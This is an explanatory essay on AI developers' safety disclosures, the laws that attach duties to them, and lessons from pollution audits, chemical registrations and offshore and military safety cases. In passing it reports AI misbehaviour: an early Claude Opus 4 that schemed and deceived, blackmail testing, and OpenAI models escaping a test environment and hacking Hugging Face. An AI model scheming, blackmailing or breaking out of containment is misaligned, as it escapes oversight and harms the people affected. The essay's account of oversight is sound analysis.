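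Anthropic made a more serious admission in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months from May 2025, the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons were not running on contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated this as the most serious matter in the document, though most press coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but was glad the company had made them, because it was not obliged to.

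Such admissions are more believable than reassurances because they go against the company's interest. But they do not show how much the company left out, and they make companies harder to compare. A developer that tests for blackmail and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never ran the test. If customers or regulators punish the first developer for its candour, they encourage others not to test, much like the company in Coglianese and Lazer's example that would rather not plan.

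### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as a group. METR's reviews of these reports offer a rare chance to compare what a company told the public with what it told an outside reviewer.

In May, METR (2026) published its first review of the section on automated research, covering the February report. METR agreed that the risk was low but did not think the report's evidence adequately supported that conclusion. In an updated version of the review, it doubted the staff survey that Anthropic relied on. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

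That possibility was the main issue in the next report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety policy. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

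In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic's sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading, mainly because it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company felt. An official checking the public report for completeness, or even accuracy, could easily have passed it.

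Anthropic gave METR access to information that ordinary readers don't have. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but was very unsure of that figure. The benchmarks alone therefore cannot show whether Anthropic's rate of progress had more than doubled.

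METR's confidence rested partly on evidence that it could not publish. METR disclosed in a companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, particularly regretted the loss of the bottleneck analysis, since METR had concluded that no bottleneck was likely to stop the acceleration, a conclusion readers have to take on trust.

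Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic alone decided what to redact, whereas for its 2025 pilot report it had asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

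A review without redactions is not necessarily more open. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the reviewers' October review for METR but made no cuts. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, so they had much less to reveal.

The public version of METR's November assessment was still useful. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared it with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted material. She could make the comparison because Anthropic had written down a number. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR's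 assessment was probably not the only reason the company later declared the threshold met.

### Whether anyone acts on a card

Safety tests have influenced some releases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards against misuse. In 2025 the research group Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and published Apollo's advice in Opus 4's model card.

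Those decisions came from the tests, which a company could run without publishing anything. Most cards appear on launch day, too late for an outside reader to influence the launch. The prospect of publication may make a company test more carefully, and criticism of one card may improve the next. After METR's criticisms in the spring, for instance, Anthropic planned to revise its February report, but those were changes to a document. Nobody appears to have shown that publishing a card led a company to delay or cancel a release. This would be hard to show because few companies build leading models and each decides what to publish.

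In a small experiment on users, Liang and colleagues took 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. Weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent in one batch of 16 models, but by only 2.2 per cent in the other batch of 26, slightly less than in the comparison group.

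The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell in the three weeks after both batches and should have affected the comparison models too. The results are weak evidence that a card attracts users. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the writer did not need to have built the model, so a detailed card on such a site is little evidence of a careful developer.

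Downloads are also a poor measure of safety. A good card should deter some users, such as a hospital that learns from it that the developer never tested the model on medical records. In this experiment, a hospital that decided not to download the model for that reason would have made the card look ineffective.

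## AI laws that attach rights and penalties to safety documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025) would give AI developers that publish a model card immunity from lawsuits over their product's errors if a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, was using the product to serve a client. Publishing a model card gives developers no immunity from lawsuits today.

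To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. It must also tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it suits.

The model specification is the text used to direct the product's behavior. It includes the system prompt, which the product receives before a user types anything; any constitution the developer uses in training; and the developer's instructions to people who rate the product's answers. The specification may prove more useful than the card, which is the developer's own description of the product. Because the specification is supposed to be the text actually in use, a leaked system prompt could show that the developer's version is false.

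A developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must give a written reason for each redaction. Nobody has to approve the reason. The bill does not provide for redactions to the model card.

### Whether a poor but complete card would qualify

The bill requires a model card to cover training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and measures against risk. The developer must also follow industry standards and describe these subjects "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers".

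A card with one vague sentence under each heading would therefore fail if a judge compared it with good cards, but it would pass if every developer of medical software published vague ones. Edelman argued that judges gradually came to accept employers' own idea of compliance with discrimination law, and the RISE Act's definition would lead judges to defer to developers in a similar way. The bill also leaves "peers" undefined, so a start-up that sells a diagnostic tool might compare its card with those of other start-ups, while an injured patient's lawyer would compare it with those of the largest laboratories.

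The standard applies only to the description of the product and sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could report in rigorous detail that its product misreads one scan in five and still qualify. Supporters could reasonably defend this, because a radiologist who knows the error rate can decide when to rely on the product.

No official would receive or check the card. The first person to assess it would probably be a judge in a lawsuit, where the developer would normally have to prove that it had met the conditions for immunity. A court would probably examine the card more closely than an official checking it for completeness. But the developer would learn whether its card was good enough only after being sued, and both sides might need experts to compare it with other companies' cards. The bill would give developers less legal certainty if courts were stricter about quality.

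A developer with an inadequate card would have no immunity, as before, but the bill sets no fine for a bad card. A careless developer therefore risks little by publishing one and hoping the card is accepted.

### What the immunity covers

The bill defines an error as a false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure to do something the product is claimed to do. The bill would therefore protect developers from many ordinary negligence claims, which often depend on whether the harm was foreseeable.

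The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, so a developer that ignored an obvious danger would not be protected, but one that was merely careless would be. The immunity also leaves in place state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, so a developer that lied in its card could still be sued.

Developers have 30 days to update their documents after they deploy a new version or discover a new and material way the product fails. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product misses a certain kind of tumour, and does not update its model card. A doctor who relies on the product misdiagnoses one patient on 20 March, within the 30 days, and another on 10 April, after the deadline. The developer keeps its immunity against the first patient unless its silence was reckless. The second patient can defeat the immunity only by showing that the missing update caused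 the harm, which would be hard if the doctor never read model cards.

The bill does not protect professionals, so a patient can sue a careless doctor. But if the product fails even though the doctor used it sensibly, the patient may have nobody to sue.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) presented this as a fair division of responsibility in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*. It argued that professionals must already check their tools and stand behind their advice, and that differing state liability rules discourage investment. It also said the bill does not create blanket immunity, because developers must first disclose enough for professionals to choose their tools well.

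Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose AI Futures Project advised on the drafting, tentatively endorsed the bill. He objected that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicted that industry lobbyists would press for wider redaction rights. Kokotajlo's objection about secrecy is the most serious, because a developer with an alarming specification might choose secrecy over immunity.

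PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists Lummis's bill as still with the Senate Commerce Committee, which received it in June 2025. The bill's proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, passed a year ago. Unless Congress enacts it by 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### California's published promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires safety documents but offers no permission or immunity in return. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

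Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in one incident. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model, a delay that would probably break this rule now.

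The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The office does not approve the framework, the report or the model.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, and a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to publish evidence that the state can use to write better rules later. This argument is strongest for a new technology, but it depends on companies publishing evidence that an official could use to contradict them.

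SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects developers who make honest mistakes but makes borderline cases hard to prosecute.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the law classes as large, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The worked example of permits showed that a cap deters few companies if it is small compared with the benefit of breaking the rule, however often the authorities catch them.

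### The complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied this. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Since OpenAI had written the framework, it was in effect interpreting its own rule.

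In September the group made a simpler allegation, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the requirements of SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

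OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control. The omission was awkward for OpenAI, which had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

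The tiers are missing either because OpenAI did the assessments but didn't publish them, in which case its transparency reports may be incomplete, or because it never did them, in which case it may have broken its own framework. The allegation is unusually easy to check because anyone can compare the framework with the system cards.

The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over either complaint. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million. A company can also reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. The law lets each company set its own rules, as the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out to Fortune. If OpenAI's framework had not mentioned tiers, the September complaint would have been much weaker, so strict enforcement could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

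SB 53 also did not cover the July incident itself (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a stolen password or a damaged database alone does not have to be reported. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the company's models hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

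### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was originally stricter than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to be closer to SB 53. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

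CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Illinois has also enacted a law based on frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

As amended, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, and bans false statements about them. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It will not approve models, but it can write rules, so New York may eventually specify what a good framework contains.

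Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they operate frontier models in the state. The statement identifies the company and its owners, so officials know whom to contact when something goes wrong. Filing is a condition of operating, as in a filing-based regime, but the statement contains no safety evidence.

### Europe's model report

The European Union asks for a document with more argument in it. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a full model report by the time they put a model on the European market. A developer that has acted in good faith and sends an interim report can take up to 15 more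 business days to finish the full one.

In the report, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins and describe the conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. This makes the report much closer to a safety case than the Californian transparency report is. But the developer does not have to wait for approval before launching the model.

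Signing lets a developer rely on the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission has promised signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not protect a company that then ignores the Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the whole Act. Meta must find another way to show that it meets all its duties, and xAI must do the same for its duties on transparency and copyright.

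The AI Office gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying incorrect or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for an offence with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer yet.

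Under the European rules, officials get a better document but the public sees less of it. Developers publish only a summary, and only when it would help assess or reduce the risks. A group like the Midas Project could not compare an unpublished report with the company's promises, so catching a weak report depends largely on the AI Office's staff.

### Federal bills

The main trade in Congress this year has been federal disclosure rules in exchange for blocking state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal attempt so far but thought it should not pass without narrower preemption and stronger federal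 powers.

The two representatives introduced a more focused bill in July, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It borrows the framework and the transparency report from the state laws and changes several details that matter:

- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law by promising almost nothing.
- Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it injured someone.
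- The maximum penalty would still be $1 million per violation, but each day would count separately. A transparency report that came 42 days late, as xAI's card for Grok 4 did, could cost $42 million.
- The ban on false statements would cover only those a developer made knowingly in a transparency report, which is narrower than California's ban.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it were fairly dangerous. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one.

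In return, states could not have imposed new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targeted. This preemption would have protected every developer, including one that broke the federal rules. Under the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act, by contrast, each manufacturer must develop a safety case to gain protection from state bans.

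Three senators then negotiated a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would create a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the trade (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards written by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

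By December the leading House bills had moved in that direction. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with two new proposals: a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. All three will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

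Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would offer waivers instead. An AI company could ask to be excused from a federal regulation for two years, renewable for up to ten, if it described the foreseeable risks and its plans for reducing them. The agency responsible for the regulation would have 90 days to object and would be presumed to consent if it didn't respond, so an understaffed agency could grant waivers by default. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August, a law against publishing intimate images without consent.

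### Broken promises and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some false safety documents, including voluntary ones. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for any factual claim at the time it makes the claim, so advertising a safety result without having run the test can break the law even if the result turns out to be right.

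The FTC has used its power over deceptive practices to enforce privacy policies since the late 1990s. Many companies had no legal duty to publish a policy, but once they did, the agency could treat a broken promise as deception. It might treat an AI developer's published safety framework the same way if customers relied on the framework.

Specific claims are easier to challenge. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53 per cent accuracy on general text. A developer's statement that the risk of catastrophe is low contains no comparable figure to test, and the FTC might struggle to show that the statement affected anyone's decision to subscribe.

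In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not accused either company of deception, but it can subpoena internal test results that readers of a system card never see. Comparing those results with the card is the most direct way to find out whether the card is misleading.

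The first penalty for deception is usually mild, often just an order to stop. Breaking that order costs more than $50,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of an earlier privacy order. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the FTC has found it much harder to recover customers' money. A developer that publishes no safety claims gives the agency little to call deceptive, so the FTC Act puts it at less risk than developers that do publish them. That is a reason to combine the Act with a law such as SB 53, which also makes it an offence to publish nothing.

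### The instruments compared

The FRONTIER Act's row describes the July text, because the full revised text has yet to appear.

| Instrument and status | What the developer writes | Who receives it | What it secures | Who judges its quality | Cost of a false or empty document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, a bill in committee | Model card, model specification and guidance for professionals | The public; guidance goes to professionals | Immunity for errors in professional use | A court, if somebody sues | Loss of immunity; fraud claims remain possible |
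| SB 53, in force | Framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | Nothing beyond compliance | Nobody beforehand; a court if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Framework, transparency reports and an ownership statement | The public and a new state office | The ownership statement is needed to operate | Nobody beforehand; the office can write rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
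| EU Code of Practice, voluntary, under the binding AI Act | Safety framework and a model report justifying the risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | A recognised way to show compliance | The AI Office, usually after launch | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Framework, transparency reports and an ownership statement | The public and the Commerce Department | The ownership statement is needed to operate; states lose power to add rules | Licensed outside assessors, for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for the ownership statement |
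| FTC Act, in force | Nothing compulsory | Consumers, for any claims the company makes | Nothing | The FTC and the courts | Usually an order to stop, then fines for breaking it |

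## What independent checking adds and what it costs

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest AI developers would hire the outside assessors who judge their precautions. Factories in Gujarat, in western India, have hired their own pollution auditors under a similar rule since 1996. Researchers who tested that arrangement in a randomised experiment found that the auditors often reported false figures.

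### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat High Court introduced the audits because official inspections were not controlling pollution. Each year a plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times, measured pollutants and sent its report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

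But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. An audit should have cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in their sample. At the price plants paid, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

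The researchers worked with the Board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the existing rules and made four changes for the rest over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900).
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
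4. In the second year they paid by accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took new measurements at some plants still under the old rules. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors at those plants had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant complying.

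The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have solved the problem.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate drops to 0.11 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the Board reserves its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits would have had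 less effect if plants had expected the Board to ignore the results.

Because the researchers tested the changes as a package, they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. But every auditor in the new scheme became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

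Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees in 2015. As of 2019 it had not introduced repeat measurements at the plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). This omission is serious because a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, and without repeat measurements nobody is likely to find out. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but did not change their rules. India's national rules of August 2025 provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

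The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to be licensed, but licensing alone did not make Gujarat's auditors reliable. Congress could copy Gujarat's more successful arrangement by having the Commerce Department assign the assessors and collect their fees. Checking the assessors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, though, because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney within days, while two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI developer's precautions are adequate.

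### Chemical registrations in Europe

The European Union runs one of the largest filing-based regimes. Under its REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier describes the chemical's properties, its hazards and how to use it safely.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first confirms that a company's registration contains every required element. Under Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), this check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. The company may start production or imports after three weeks unless ECHA has told it that something is missing.

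Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) examined the dossiers companies had filed, judging each separately on several kinds of information, such as whether the chemical harms reproduction or builds up in living things. BfR (2018) reported the results for the chemicals sold in the largest volumes, and Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, reported the final figures for the next group.

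| Tonnes a year | Compliant | Non-compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

Many of the problems came from missing tests. In about 70 per cent of cases, companies departed from the standard tests, for example by using data on a similar chemical or arguing that a test was unnecessary. The regulation allows this, partly to spare animals, if the company justifies it, but BfR often found the justification inadequate.

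The percentages are averages across the kinds of information, so the share of dossiers with at least one fault must be higher. If a dossier had a 24 per cent chance of failing on each of eight subjects, and the failures were independent, about 89 per cent of dossiers would fail on at least one. Failures probably cluster in the worst dossiers, so the true figure is likely to be lower. BfR's *Mind the Gap* reports that ECHA had checked more than 1,000 dossiers by the end of 2013 and found 69 per cent non-compliant in some respect. But ECHA had not chosen most of them at random, so that figure is not a reliable estimate for the rest.

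The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5 per cent of dossiers. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020), the European Commission cited the German work and raised the minimum to 20 per cent, with deadlines of the end of 2023 for chemicals above 100 tonnes and the end of 2027 for the others. The National Law Review reported that by the end of 2024 ECHA had checked 23 per cent of all registrations and 34 per cent of those above 100 tonnes.

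When ECHA finds a gap, it can order the company to supply the missing information by a deadline, and the company generally keeps its registration in the meantime. Suppose a safety study costs €500,000 and ECHA checks one dossier in five. A company that leaves the study out has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay for it later. Its expected cost is €100,000, so on average it saves money by leaving the study out. National authorities can impose penalties, but unless companies expect them, more checking will lead to corrections in individual dossiers without giving companies much reason to file complete ones in the first place.

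The Commission had planned to change this by revising REACH. The revision would have let ECHA revoke non-compliant registrations and made every registration expire after ten years, according to *Official Announcement*, a summary by the trade service ChemRadar. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. She argued that companies needed legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Under the existing rules, a company will rarely lose access to the market because of a poor dossier.

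### Safety cases in the North Sea

Britain requires a regulator to accept the safety document before an offshore oil platform can operate. It adopted this rule after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before and missed the weaknesses in how shifts handed over such work.

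Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in 1990 that inspectors could not make a platform safe by checking it against detailed rules. He wanted each operator to work out how its platform could kill people and show what it was doing to prevent that. Regulations from 1992 required operators to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The case had to identify hazards that could cause a major accident, show that the operator had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and describe a refuge where the crew could survive a fire until they escaped. From late 1995, no existing platform could operate without a case that HSE had accepted. HSE inspectors could then visit the platform and compare it with the safety case.

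Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. At the time, the United States relied mainly on detailed rules and inspections.

This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of safety cases. Europe's figures include Norway, which has its own system, and the regions differ in their platforms, weather and workforces. British operators had also begun fitting better emergency valves on their pipelines before the 1992 regulations, so some of any improvement over time would be due to the valves rather than the safety case.

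Acceptance also did not guarantee that operators would maintain their equipment. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found widespread problems with the upkeep of systems meant to prevent or contain major accidents. Inspectors could check whether the fire pumps described in a safety case still worked, which the original review of the document could not do.

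### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the safety case had missed the main dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent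 of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ agreed without properly checking the work.

The Nimrod was checked by a manufacturer that knew the design, a customer that could reject the work, and an outside adviser, but this scrutiny was less independent than it appeared. The Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and certified that it was safe, and it wanted the project finished. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to satisfy an agency outside the oil business. The government created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

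Haddon-Cave concluded in his Review that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He recommended that the people running the aircraft write shorter documents themselves, and proposed calling these "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

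### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks poor workmanship is only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer who sets out to prove that a fuel leak cannot reach a hot duct may stop looking after finding one reassuring calculation. Leveson would instead ask engineers to find every way the system could become dangerous, then remove or control each one.

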